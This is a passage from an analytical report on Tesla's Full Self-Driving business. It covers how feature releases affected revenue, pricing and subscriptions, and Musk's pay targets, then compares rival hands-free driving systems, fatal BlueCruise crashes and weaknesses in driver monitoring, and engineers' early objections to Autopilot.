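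Releasing a feature early changes the quarter in which Tesla counts the revenue, but not the total. Under the accounting rules, the timing depends on whether customers have received the feature, not on how well it drives. A company that wants a better quarter therefore has a reason to release a feature before the quarter ends, even if another two months of testing would improve it.

### Three releases in the accounts

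Tesla has put a figure on the revenue from three releases:

| Release | Revenue counted | Total revenue that quarter | Net profit that quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Summon (third quarter of 2019) | $30 million | $6.3 billion | $143 million |
| FSD Beta for all North American buyers (fourth quarter of 2022) | $324 million | $24.3 billion | $3.7 billion |
| FSD for the Cybertruck, and features such as Actually Smart Summon (third quarter of 2024) | $326 million | $25.18 billion | $2.17 billion |

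About 400,000 people had the beta by January 2023, so the second release was worth roughly $810 per buyer, a small part of what most of them had paid.

The figures for the third release come from Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2024), a quarterly report to the American financial regulator. Tesla didn't divide the $326 million between the Cybertruck pickup and Actually Smart Summon, so outsiders can't tell what either earned. Fortune's *Tesla posts higher than expected profit on delivery growth* (2024) noted that both releases came as the quarter was ending.

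The $326 million release was only 1.3% of Tesla's revenue, but it contributed up to 12% of the company's $2.78 billion profit before tax because it came with almost no new cost. It was equal to 15% of net profit, but that comparison overstates its contribution because net profit is measured after tax and the $326 million is not. None of these percentages shows how much customers spent on FSD that quarter, since many had paid earlier.

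FSD was only one of several reasons Tesla's profit rose from a year earlier. Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2024) also lists cheaper production, more deliveries, growth in its energy business and higher sales of regulatory credits, which other carmakers buy to meet emissions rules. Operating income rose by $953 million, but a much larger tax bill absorbed much of the gain, and net profit rose by $314 million.

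The release had its clearest effect on the gross margin of the car business, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the cars, which investors watch closely. The margin rose from 18.7% to 20.1% in a year. Assuming the $326 million carried no cost, the margin would have been 18.8% without it, so this one accounting entry produced almost all of the improvement.

Tesla can count that revenue only once. A year later its operating profit fell by 40%, and it listed lower FSD revenue among the causes, along with tariffs and lower sales of regulatory credits, WardsAuto reported. A company that had a good quarter because of a release needs another release a year later to avoid an unflattering comparison.

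At the end of September 2024, Tesla had $3.61 billion of deferred revenue in the category that includes FSD, which also covers internet connections, free charging and over-the-air updates. Tesla's *Revenue Recognition*, a note to its 2025 accounts, shows that the company added $1,083 million to this category during 2025 and counted $956 million from it as revenue. In 2024, it added $1,343 million and counted $1,188 million as revenue. Tesla therefore deferred slightly more than it recognized in both years.

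Musk has conceded that cars with Hardware 3 can't drive unsupervised, so some early buyers may never receive what they paid for. On its October 2026 earnings call, Tesla skipped a question about upgrades for those cars that was among the five most popular with shareholders, according to *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026).

### A rising price and fewer buyers

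The price of FSD rose fivefold while most of its buyers were still waiting for city driving, and fell after they had it.

| Date | American price | What most buyers could use |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | $3,000, on top of $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot | Nothing beyond Enhanced Autopilot |
| October 2020 | $10,000 | Highway features, Summon, stopping at traffic lights |
| September 2022 | $15,000 | The same, with city streets for those who passed the Safety Score |
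| April 2024 | $8,000, or $99 a month | City streets |
| February 2026 | $99 a month only | City streets, parking, starting from a parking space |

Musk repeatedly told customers that the price would rise as the software neared completion. This gave them a reason to buy early, and those who believed him could see $10,000 for an unfinished product as a bargain.

Fewer Tesla buyers chose FSD as its price rose. By outside estimates, 37% of new Tesla buyers took it in 2019, 22% in 2020 and 12% in 2021. At American prices of about $6,000 in 2019 and $10,000 in 2021, FSD sales would have fallen from roughly $222,000 to $120,000 for every 100 cars sold. The higher price probably explains only part of the decline, because Tesla opened its Shanghai factory in this period and began selling many more cars in China, where few buyers chose FSD.

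In the spring of 2024 Tesla gave American owners with compatible cars a free month of FSD, which by then ran on the end-to-end network. Press reports put the share who subscribed afterwards at about 2%. Musk replied that take-up was much higher, according to 42HOW's *Tesla's AI Advancements* (2025). Both claims can be true, because the 2% covered only people who subscribed after the trial, while Musk could have been counting everyone who had bought FSD over the previous eight years. In October 2025 about 12% of Tesla's cars on the road belonged to paying FSD customers, according to VectorShift's summary of Tesla's earnings call (2025).

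A 2% conversion rate is poor for a free trial of a product that Tesla expected to transform the company. It suggests that better software alone would not persuade many existing owners to pay at that point.

### Subscriptions, and the end of free lane keeping

In early 2026, Tesla stopped selling FSD outright in most markets and removed lane keeping from the standard equipment of new cars in North America. Stumpf pointed out in *Tesla Now Has Nearly 1.5 Million FSD Subscribers* that a basic Toyota Camry can centre itself in a highway lane, while the buyer of a new Tesla gets only adaptive cruise control and has to subscribe to FSD for anything more.

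The switch to subscriptions changed what Tesla gains from a new feature. When Tesla sold FSD outright, customers paid up front, but Tesla had to release features before it could count the money as revenue. A subscriber pays $99 a month and can cancel at any time, so Tesla now has to keep drivers satisfied every month. At that rate, it takes 81 months, almost seven years, to collect the last outright price of $8,000.

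Subscriptions could make the product safer, since a driver frightened by a bad turn can cancel, whereas someone who had paid $15,000 could only complain. But subscribers notice some faults much more often than others. A driver may get several attention warnings in one commute and never have a serious crash. Tesla therefore benefits quickly from removing an irritating warning, while the consequences of removing a necessary one may take years to appear. Tesla loosened its attention checks in May and November 2026, after the switch to subscriptions. It had announced this plan before the switch, though, so the new payment model can't be the only reason.

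Tesla's "active FSD subscriptions" rose from 0.85 million in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.28 million a year later, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). Tesla Mag's *Résultats Tesla T3 2026 en direct* (2026), citing the company's quarterly document, reported 1.74 million at the end of September 2026.

The term is misleading, because Tesla includes everyone who bought FSD outright. In July 2026, when the total was 1.48 million, its finance chief said 55% had bought the package and 45% were paying monthly. By October about half, or roughly 870,000 people, were paying monthly. If they all paid the American price, they would bring in about $258 million every quarter, nearly as much as the one-off release of 2024. That is under 1% of Tesla's $28 billion revenue for the quarter. It is more significant compared with operating profit, which had fallen to $718 million, although running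 the service and developing the software also cost money.

The share of new Teslas in North America delivered with FSD rose from about 55% in the second quarter of 2026 to more than 75% in the third. According to Teslarati's *Tesla buyers are buying for Full Self-Driving and not for the car* (2026), Tesla told shareholders that FSD was "driving demand", and Musk wrote that people were buying FSD "with a car attached".

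The figures don't establish that. Someone who only wants lane keeping on the highway now has to take FSD to get it, and Tesla counts that person the same as someone who wants city driving. Gazzetta.gr's *Το 75% των νέων αγοραστών Tesla στη Βόρεια Αμερική επιλέγει το FSD* notes that every new car also comes with a free month, though some customers pay from the start, and that Tesla hasn't disclosed how long subscribers stay. Total deliveries fell 2% from a year earlier, but that comparison is a little unfair to Tesla because American buyers had rushed to use an expiring tax credit in 2025 and a battery shortage held back production in 2026. Tesla also reported its largest backlog of orders in four years.

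### Ten million subscriptions and Musk's pay

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved a pay award for Musk worth up to about $1 trillion in shares over ten years. He earns it in stages by raising the company's market value and meeting operating targets, one of which is 10 million active FSD subscriptions.

Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) states that its published subscriber count, which excludes free trials, follows the definition in the award. Almost all of the 1.74 million subscribers have the supervised version, so Tesla can approach the target without selling a car that drives itself. Crashes also don't affect the count.

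The award's target of ten million subscriptions is about the total number of cars Tesla had delivered by the autumn of 2026. Tesla added about 260,000 subscriptions in the third quarter. At that pace it would reach the target in almost eight more years, within the award's term. A higher price would bring in more money per customer but might slow subscription growth, so the award gives Musk a personal reason to prefer many subscribers at a low price. It also gives him a reason to make FSD the only way to get lane keeping.

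Tesla's directors could answer that they want the chief executive's pay to depend on people choosing the product, and that customers won't choose one they consider dangerous. This is reasonable to the extent that customers can judge the danger. The disputes over Tesla's crash figures show that customers have little evidence beyond their own uneventful drives and the company's claims.

### Forecasts that helped to sell the product

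Customers paid for FSD before it was finished, and Musk was usually the one who told them when to expect it. In October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 and told customers that a Tesla bought that day would gain value because its owner could send it out to earn fares. Neither forecast came true.

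In Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Musk is still "essentially, 100% confident" that Tesla can make unsupervised driving much safer than a human. His dates for approval in China have also slipped. In November 2025 he expected it in February or March 2026, in January he hoped for the following month, and in April he pointed to the third quarter, according to IT之家's *马斯克承认特斯拉 FSD 在华无领先优势，正积极争取监管审批加速落地* (2026). The third quarter ended without approval. Tesla sells the package there for a single payment of 64,000 yuan, so Chinese customers are still paying in advance.

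Tesla's wrong forecasts weren't necessarily dishonest, since many engineers outside the company also expected self-driving cars by about 2020. But the forecasts raised the price that customers would pay, and Tesla kept using new dates to attract buyers after it had missed the old ones. In August 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco allowed California buyers to sue as a group over Tesla's claim that their cars had all the hardware needed for self-driving.

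### The dispute over the names

The product's name also suggests what it can do. In 2019 IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them the names but not the brands. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with no more than a third for each of the other names. Most of these drivers had never used the system, and owners presumably know more, so the survey is better evidence of what people expect when they shop than of how they drive.

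California's DMV brought the most serious case in July 2022, accusing Tesla of deceiving customers with the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability and with the "no action required" claim that Widen and Koopman had also cited. Tesla replied that it told customers to supervise the car, that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the case violated its freedom of speech. While the case was pending, California passed a law that banned names for partial automation that would make a reasonable person think the car drives itself.

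An administrative judge sided with the DMV and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted the finding in December 2025 but put off the penalty to give Tesla time to comply. Tesla had already added "Supervised" to the name Full Self-Driving in 2024. The DMV dropped the suspension in February 2026, when it announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in the state. Tesla went to court to overturn the finding.

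Tesla kept selling in California without interruption during more than three years of proceedings. It changed the name there when a sales ban became likely, much as it gave up the name Full Self-Driving in Europe when it needed Germany's vote. It kept the name in the rest of the United States, where it faced no such threat.

### Did the money drive the releases?

The accounts show that Tesla had a financial motive to release features. Showing that this motive affected its decisions would require evidence that Tesla released a feature it would otherwise have held back or released later.

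The timing of Tesla's releases offers some evidence that weak sales prompted them. Tesla removed the lane-change confirmation in April 2019, three days after the end of a quarter in which deliveries fell 31% from the previous quarter. But the release came too late to add to that quarter's revenue, and Tesla had planned unconfirmed lane changes since the previous October and tested them for weeks. Poor sales might well have hurried the release, but Tesla could have made it at the same time even if sales had been good. Weak sales also can't explain every release, since Tesla released the first FSD Beta in October 2020, shortly after reporting record deliveries.

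The timing of releases within a quarter is slightly stronger evidence that accounting played a part. Smart Summon arrived in the last week of September 2019, and the releases that brought in $326 million came near the end of September 2024, but the wide release of the beta came in the middle of a quarter. Three releases are too few to establish a pattern, and many companies set their engineers quarterly deadlines. If accounting influenced these releases, it probably shifted their dates by weeks and didn't affect whether Tesla released the features.

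Tesla's management knew how much depended on FSD. Musk said in June 2022 that solving self-driving was the difference between Tesla being worth a lot of money and being "worth basically zero". A Tesla representative called the Dutch approval "mission critical". In March 2024 Musk ordered staff in North America to demonstrate FSD to every buyer before handing over the car. This was plainly a sales measure, but he gave the order in the last week of a weak quarter and acknowledged that it would slow deliveries, which suggests he was not interested only in that quarter's results. None of this shows that anyone at Tesla overruled a safety objection for the sake of revenue. Records showing when engineers considered a feature ready and when Tesla released it would be much better evidence.

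Technical progress also explains some of this history, because it determined what the software could do at each stage. Tesla automated highways before city streets because highways are easier, and it could not have released version 12 before training the network. But technical progress doesn't explain why Tesla left out cheap safeguards, such as a dead man's switch for Summon or a software limit on where Autosteer would engage.

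Tesla also wanted data. Customers had driven more than 6 billion miles with FSD by October 2025, and engineers can learn from their interventions where the software fails. That would help explain why the beta grew from a thousand drivers to 400,000. Tesla can collect some of the same data by running the software in the background while a human drives and comparing its choices with the driver's, but engineers can't learn that way how other people react to what the software does. Tesla collects the data to build a product it intends to sell, so this motive is partly commercial too.

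Finally, Musk may believe that the software saves lives. In October 2016 he told reporters that anyone whose negative articles put people off autonomous vehicles was "killing people". On that view, every month of delay means more deaths, so he would want quick releases even if they earned nothing. Most of the record fits both this belief and the profit motive, because both favour releasing more features to more people.

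Tesla's safety claims and its commercial interests favor different decisions on lane keeping. Tesla has long claimed that Autopilot makes driving much safer. If it were acting on that belief, it would keep lane keeping in every car, as it did from 2019, and would be reluctant to charge $99 a month for it. In 2026 Tesla removed lane keeping from the standard package, when doing so would increase subscriptions and help Musk towards his target. Tesla may believe that FSD is safer still and want to move drivers to it, but buyers who don't subscribe get neither. The California case gave Tesla a reason to retire the name Autopilot, but Tesla could have kept lane keeping standard under another name.

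## Hands-free driving from other carmakers

General Motors (GM) let its customers take their hands off the wheel in 2017, seven years before Tesla did. Its system, Super Cruise, worked only on highways that GM had mapped in advance, and only while a camera detected that the driver was watching the road. Drivers could use Tesla's Autopilot, which like Super Cruise is a Level 2 system, in far more places.

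### Super Cruise on mapped freeways

Super Cruise first came on a single car, the Cadillac CT6. Axios' *What we're driving* describes how it worked. The driver turned on adaptive cruise control, waited for an icon to show that Super Cruise was available, and pressed a button on the wheel. A green light bar in the wheel then signalled that it was safe to let go. If the driver looked away for too long, the bar flashed and the seat vibrated. Drivers who kept triggering warnings lost the use of the system.

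A car with Super Cruise found its position by satellite and compared it with a map made by lidar. In June 2018 the map covered more than 130,000 miles of limited-access freeway in the United States and Canada (Fortune, 2018). Drivers could not switch Super Cruise on anywhere else. Tesla asked for much the same restriction in its manual, but GM enforced it with software, so the man who died at Williston could not have used Super Cruise on US-27A.

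Mapping was slow and expensive because somebody had to survey each road with a lidar-equipped vehicle. In Fortune's view, GM was moving slowly and leaving plenty of room for competitors.

### What GM relaxed and what it kept

GM first loosened the road limit in 2019. GM TechLink, the company's bulletin for dealers' technicians, announced over 70,000 more miles of road, including divided highways with some junctions and traffic lights. The driver still had to deal with the lights. GM was now allowing hands-free driving on divided roads with junctions, where Tesla's hands-on system had already failed to prevent crashes at Williston and Delray Beach.

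Customers had by then driven 2.5 million miles with Super Cruise, five times the distance Tesla cited when it dropped the lane-change confirmation, but still very little. Even if they had never crashed, the rule of three would show only that the crash rate was below 1.2 per million miles, a limit more than three times the rate Tesla was reporting for Autopilot.

For the 2021 and 2022 models, GM still required a barrier or median between the car and oncoming traffic, according to GM TechLink's *Updated Super Cruise Driver Escalation and Lane Change Features*. Later in 2022 it dropped that limit too, adding undivided highways as it doubled the map to 400,000 miles. In February 2024 it announced it would nearly double the map again. ABI Research's *General Motors Almost Doubles Super Cruise Coverage* calculated that GM added 269,000 miles in the four years to 2022 and was adding 350,000 in less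 than two years.

The car also took over more of the driving. At first it could not change lanes. From 2021 it could change lanes when the driver signalled, and from 2022 it could decide to overtake by itself. Rufiange, in *GM's Super Cruise System Now Available For Over One Million Miles*, also lists towing among the later additions. Towing significantly changed the operating conditions, because a trailer lengthens the stopping distance.

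GM kept the camera, the requirement to watch the road and the rule that Super Cruise works only on mapped roads, but the mapped-road rule became less restrictive. In 2017 the system was limited to roads where nothing could cross the car's path. By 2024 it also worked on some two-lane highways with oncoming traffic. A GM vice president said in the company's announcement that lidar maps gave it "an operating domain where we are confident". Those maps show where the lanes run, but not whether an oncoming driver is drifting across the centre line.

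Super Cruise spread from one luxury sedan to nearly 750,000 vehicles across 23 models, and drivers had used it for a billion hands-free miles by April 2026, according to GM (2026). Six months earlier, the company had claimed that nobody had attributed a crash to the system (Dnistran, 2025, *GM Says Super Cruise Has 500,000+ Users*). But the driver of a Level 2 system is responsible for whatever happens, so a crash could occur with Super Cruise on and not be attributed to it. On average, about 11 people die per billion miles driven in the United States, though fewer on highways alone. A billion miles is therefore enough for a full count of the serious crashes with Super Cruise on to be quite informative.

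### The other hands-free systems

Nissan introduced hands-free driving in Japan in 2019, and Ford launched BlueCruise in 2021. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, wrote on Twitter that Ford had tested the system in the real world so that its customers didn't have to. He was clearly criticizing Tesla, which had started its FSD Beta six months earlier, and his message shows that a carmaker could also compete by promising caution.

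| System | First hands-free use | Roads | Who decides on a lane change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM Super Cruise | 2017 | Mapped freeways, then undivided highways too | The driver from 2021, the software too from 2022 |
| Nissan ProPILOT 2.0 | 2019 | Mapped highways | The software proposes, and the driver confirms with hands on the wheel |
| Ford BlueCruise | 2021 | Mapped limited-access highways | The driver from 2022, the software too in the 2025 version |
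| BMW Highway Assistant | 2022 | Limited-access highways | The software proposes, and from 2023 the driver can confirm by looking at the mirror |
| Rivian | 2025 | Highways, then most roads with clear lane markings | The driver |

BMW's mirror check has drivers approve a lane change by looking roughly where a careful driver would look anyway. This is a clever way to deal with drivers who confirm lane changes out of habit.

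Rivian, an American maker of electric trucks, moved furthest from GM's original limits. In December 2025 it expanded hands-free driving from about 135,000 miles of highway to 3.5 million miles of road. The system follows the lane but doesn't stop for traffic lights or stop signs, which the driver has to notice. Autopilot had the same limitation at Key Largo in 2019. Rivian's system is safer than the Autopilot of that time because it has a camera on the driver, but the driver's hands may be off the wheel when a stop sign appears.

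Hyundai's Highway Driving Assist 2 could help with lane changes but still required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. The group had planned a Level 3 system for the Genesis G90 and Kia EV9 in 2023 but postponed it. GM planned to go beyond Super Cruise with Ultra Cruise, which it announced in 2021 and meant to drive hands-free in 95% of situations. It cancelled the separate product in early 2024 and continued to expand Super Cruise.

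### Two crashes with BlueCruise

Ford's system had both safeguards the NTSB had recommended to other carmakers after the Williston crash. It limited hands-free driving to suitable roads and monitored the driver's eyes. In early 2024, two crashes within eight days killed three people. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode. The main account is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

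On the evening of 24 February, a Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E was travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia when it hit a stationary Hyundai and pushed it into a Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died.

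Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars braked or steered. In both cases the car ahead had just moved aside to avoid the stopped vehicle, which suggests that an attentive driver could have done the same. Avoiding it was not easy in Philadelphia, where the driver ahead lost control while swerving and hit a barrier, but the NTSB concluded that both Ford drivers had enough time to respond.

Ford had designed its cruise control to ignore stationary objects at high speed to avoid false alarms, since braking hard for no reason on a motorway is also dangerous. NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) puts the threshold at 62 mph, while the NTSB puts it at 65. Both are well below 80 mph, a speed at which drivers could use BlueCruise hands-free. Emergency braking was still available, but it required very high confidence from both camera and radar, and Ford told the NTSB that it would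 not expect the system to react in conditions like these.

Ford's choice to have its cruise control ignore stopped vehicles above a certain speed was reasonable when the driver was steering. It is much harder to defend in a hands-free system, because the driver became the only dependable protection against a stopped car in the lane. The owner's manual warned that the cruise control could not prevent collisions, but it did not mention that speed. Ford's customers were as poorly informed about this limitation as Tesla's had been about crossing trucks.

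### What the camera accepted as attention

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station. The car had twice warned him to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked at the central screen for four seconds and at the road for one, in three glances of no more than 0.4 seconds each. The car classified him as attentive throughout.

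Ford's software first warned drivers after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could therefore look away for 4.9 seconds, glance back for 0.2, and repeat this for the whole trip without a warning. That driver would be looking away 96% of the time and, at 74.7 mph, would travel about 540 feet between glances at the road.

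The NTSB compared Ford's rules with those of Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, which requires eye tracking for its top rating.

| Situation | Ford's system in the two cars | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | No limit | Limit of 10 seconds in any 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
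| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Counted as looking at the road | The car must detect it |

In San Antonio, the driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a system that met the European criteria should have detected his distraction. It is less clear whether another warning would have saved the Honda's driver, since two had already failed to keep the distracted driver's eyes on the road.

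In Philadelphia the camera had a different weakness. It recorded the driver looking at the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash, but an image showed her holding a rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators had a man sit in the same posture in a similar car and look at a phone held in the same place. The software recorded him as watching the road every time. Ford had mounted the camera on the steering column, facing the driver, so it could not see anything between the wheel and the windscreen.

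That driver was also drunk, possibly affected by cannabis, and driving 27 mph over the limit. She was awaiting trial on a charge of homicide while driving under the influence when Newsday reported on the investigation. Ford had not designed the camera to detect impairment, so stricter rules about phones might not have prevented this crash. Hands-free driving also stayed on in work zones with lower speed limits unless lanes narrowed or closed. The car's speed-limiting function was optional, and even with it on, drivers could choose to go 20 mph over the limit.

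The NTSB called Ford's camera an improvement on steering-wheel sensors, so these crashes are a poor reason to go back to those sensors. A longer reset and a cumulative limit are software changes, and Euro NCAP has shown that carmakers can test for both. But the crashes do show that a buyer learns very little from knowing that a system has a camera, because two systems with similar cameras can differ by a factor of ten in how long they require a driver to look at the road.

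A camera may also make people too confident. The NTSB cites an IIHS survey of owners of three makes, in which 12% to 52%, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. The figure was highest for Super Cruise, which had the tightest limits of the three systems. Perhaps hands-free driving feels more automatic, or GM's owners had seen fewer mistakes because GM limited the system to easy roads.

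### What Ford and the regulators did next

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum that Ford staff monitored. The data Ford's cars sent back did not include whether an airbag had gone off. The NTSB wrote that without Ford's help, neither its investigators nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. This makes any carmaker's claim of a clean record, including GM's, harder to check.

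The NTSB asked Ford to change the camera rules in its new vehicles, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is active and set tighter limits on speeding. It also asked NHTSA to require adequate driver monitoring in every new Level 2 car. According to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*, Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration" and pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk.

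NHTSA had opened a preliminary evaluation in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. The analysis covers 129,222 Mach-Es and four frontal crashes, including the two fatal ones. For these and other Fords with similar systems, the agency had identified 32 crashes and collected 2,004 other reports, many from owners surprised that the cruise control had not slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle. The agency sent Ford further questions in June 2025. ArcaMax reported that the investigation was still open when the NTSB presented its findings on 31 March 2026.

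### From hands-free to eyes-off

In a Level 3 system, the car, not the driver, watches the road. Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker to sell more than a small number of cars with one. Its Drive Pilot reached customers in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada. It worked only on certain motorways, in heavy traffic and at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes raised the maximum speed to 95 km/h in Germany in 2025.

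Early in 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class because too few people had bought an expensive system with so few uses. It promoted a Level 2 system for city streets instead. The Miami Herald reported in April that both Mercedes and BMW were scaling back their work on eyes-off driving. With Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system, Mercedes had taken responsibility for watching the road, but only under narrow conditions. Its removal is probably the clearest sign that customers prefer Level 2 systems that work in many more places, even if they must stay responsible themselves, although cost mattered too.

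GM plans to offer eyes-off driving as early as 2028 in the electric Cadillac Escalade IQ, though this depends on development and validation, according to GM's *Everything you need to know about Super Cruise today*. The car will have lidar, and GM wants to extend the system to petrol models afterwards, according to InsideEVs (2026). Ford also plans a Level 3 system for 2028.

Super Cruise already earns GM some money. GM (2025) reported more than 500,000 active subscribers in its third-quarter results, nearly twice as many as a year earlier. InsideEVs (2026) reported that GM had more than 620,000 subscribers by the end of 2025 and earned about $234 million from them that year. Tesla's monthly subscribers could bring in slightly more than that in a single quarter. GM also reported $5.4 billion of deferred revenue, but that includes OnStar, its much larger connected-car service.

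The amounts are too small to matter much to GM's profit today, but they give the company a reason to put Super Cruise in more cars and make it useful on more trips. In *Building the driver of the future*, Haq (2026), who runs vehicle autonomy at GM, describes a larger ambition to bring advanced automation to personal cars "at massive scale". GM has pursued this goal since it stopped funding its robotaxi business in late 2024.

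### China's price war and the Xiaomi crash

Competition moved much faster in China. On 10 February 2025 BYD, the country's largest carmaker, announced that almost all its models would come with driver assistance at no extra cost. These included a hatchback priced at 69,800 yuan (less than $10,000), not much more than Tesla charges for FSD alone in China. BYD's chairman, Wang Chuanfu, predicted that such systems would become as indispensable as seat belts within two or three years.

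The cheapest version of BYD's system drove on highways, and more expensive ones also handled city streets. In March its rivals Geely and Chery announced systems for their own ranges. Both must have been working on the technology long before February, so the dates don't show that they rushed the engineering. Xpeng, Li Auto and brands that use Huawei's software were already selling city driving, so even a cheap car was expected to have highway assistance.

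On the night of 29 March, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province where roadworks had closed the lane, killing all three people in the car. According to Xiaomi, the car was driving itself at 116 km/h when it detected the obstacle, warned the driver and began to slow down. She took over about a second later, and the car hit the barrier at about 97 km/h, a few seconds after the warning. Xiaomi said that the car's emergency braking did not respond to barriers or traffic cones.

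Unlike the BlueCruise drivers, this driver reacted. A camera might have kept her more alert beforehand, and the car had warned her about distraction some minutes earlier. But the software detected the barrier so late that even a prompt driver had very little time. Driver monitoring can't make up for a late warning at high speed unless the driver has already seen the hazard.

Eighteen days after the crash, China's industry ministry called in representatives of about 60 carmakers and suppliers. It told them to test their systems properly before release and to stop exaggerating what the systems could do. The companies could no longer advertise Level 2 systems as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, or use customers to test unfinished versions. They also faced closer control of over-the-air updates. The ban on customer testing would have ruled out the way Tesla developed FSD Beta in the United States.

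In September 2025 the ministry followed up with draft mandatory safety standards for Level 2 systems, which it planned to apply to new models from January 2027. The draft requires carmakers to monitor drivers' hands and eyes, keep the systems within the conditions they were designed for and record data for investigators. The NTSB has asked for rules like these in the United States since 2017. NHTSA still has no performance standard for driver monitoring, while the EU has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

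### Did competition loosen the limits?

Judging by the release dates, carmakers seem to have copied one another in requiring less of drivers. Tesla stopped requiring drivers to confirm lane changes in 2019, GM introduced automatic lane changes in 2022, and Ford did so in 2025. GM allowed hands-free driving in 2017, and Tesla stopped requiring force on the wheel in 2024. By the end of 2025, several carmakers offered both hands-free driving and automatic lane changes. But the releases were often years apart, and better sensors and software would have made the same features possible without competition.

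The marketing is stronger evidence of commercial pressure. GM advertised in 2024 that its network was nearly six times as large as that of any other hands-free system. ABI Research told the industry that map coverage would be a key difference between competing products. When carmakers compete on how many miles of road their systems cover, restricting a system to certain roads is still a safeguard, but it also puts the carmaker at a disadvantage. Rivian therefore had a commercial reason to expand its coverage to 3.5 million miles, whatever it thought of the risk.

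Carmakers could also benefit from better safeguards when outside groups rated them. In 2020, Euro NCAP graded Tesla's Model 3 only "moderate" despite its excellent technical performance, because it did too little to keep the driver involved. Consumer Reports, which gave extra points to cars that monitored the driver's eyes, ranked GM's Super Cruise first that year and Ford's BlueCruise first in 2023, when Autopilot fell to seventh. GM and Ford could advertise such results as well as mileage.

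But the ratings reflected only what each tester measured. When IIHS rated Level 2 safeguards in March 2024, it found only Lexus's Teammate acceptable. It rated Super Cruise marginal and BlueCruise poor, though Consumer Reports had judged Ford's system much less harshly a year earlier. The NTSB noted that the two organisations had disagreed about some of the same vehicles and that neither tested how cruise control responds to a stationary car. A buyer comparing hands-free systems in 2023 could easily find out how many miles of road each one covered, but not that a glance of a fifth of a second was enough to meet BlueCruise's attention requirement.

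## Engineers who objected and leaders who left

Some of Tesla's developers worried as early as 2015 that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Didn't Add Eye-Tracking And Steering Wheel Sensors To Autopilot Over Cost*. That was a year before the Williston crash and eight years before Tesla recalled two million cars over the same weakness. Outsiders know about such disagreements mainly from press interviews with former employees, along with one engineer's sworn testimony, a regulator's notes and a lawsuit.

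### Eye tracking and wheel sensors

In May 2018 the Wall Street Journal reported that Tesla's engineers had repeatedly discussed better ways to monitor drivers, using either an eye-tracking camera or more sensors in the steering wheel. Executives including Musk rejected both. According to Thubron's *Tesla refutes reports it rejected extra autopilot safety features over costs*, they thought the equipment was ineffective, too expensive and likely to annoy drivers. An unnamed source quoted by Ubergizmo (2018) said, "It came down to cost, and Elon was confident we wouldn't need it."

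Musk replied on Twitter that the story was false and that Tesla had rejected eye tracking "for being ineffective, not for cost". In a milder statement, reproduced by Tesla Motors Club (2018), the company said it had explored many technologies and chosen a torque sensor with visual and audio alerts, and that it would keep evaluating others.

Musk and the Journal disagree less than his reply suggests, since the Journal had also listed ineffectiveness among the reasons. One anonymous source isn't enough to establish how much cost mattered. GM was already selling a car that tracked its driver's attention by camera, which is fairly good evidence that the idea could work.

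The end of the source's remark may explain more than the part about cost. At the end of 2015, Musk was saying publicly that Teslas would drive themselves within about two years. Anyone who believed that would expect equipment for watching the driver to be useless soon. Such a forecast weakens the case for almost any safeguard that depends on a human driver, and when the forecast is wrong, drivers are left without the safeguard.

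### The promise of October 2016

The fullest account of the early disputes is a New York Times investigation from December 2021, which Deccan Herald reprinted. The reporters interviewed 19 people who had worked on Autopilot over the previous decade. All spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. Musk and a senior Tesla lawyer did not answer requests for comment.

Some engineers objected to the name Autopilot before the product existed, and suggested "Copilot" instead. At a meeting in mid-2015, a manager named Hal Ockerse proposed a chip and other hardware that would monitor Autopilot's components and provide a backup if one failed. Autopilot had malfunctioned on Musk's drive that morning. Two people with knowledge of the meeting said that Musk rejected the idea because it would slow the work, and berated Ockerse for suggesting it.

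In October 2016, Musk surprised the engineering team by announcing that every new Tesla had the hardware for full self-driving. Slashdot's *Elon Musk Rolled Out Autopilot Despite Engineers' Safety Concerns, Says Report* recounts an August 2017 Wall Street Journal report that engineers had not believed the system was ready to control a car safely. At a meeting, someone asked Sterling Anderson, who ran the Autopilot programme, how Tesla could call the product "Full Self-Driving". "This was Elon's decision," he answered, according to employees quoted in Electrek's *WSJ casts negative light on Tesla’s Autopilot ambitions*. Two former employees told the Times that Anderson had also warned the sales and marketing teams against using the words "autonomous" and "self-driving".

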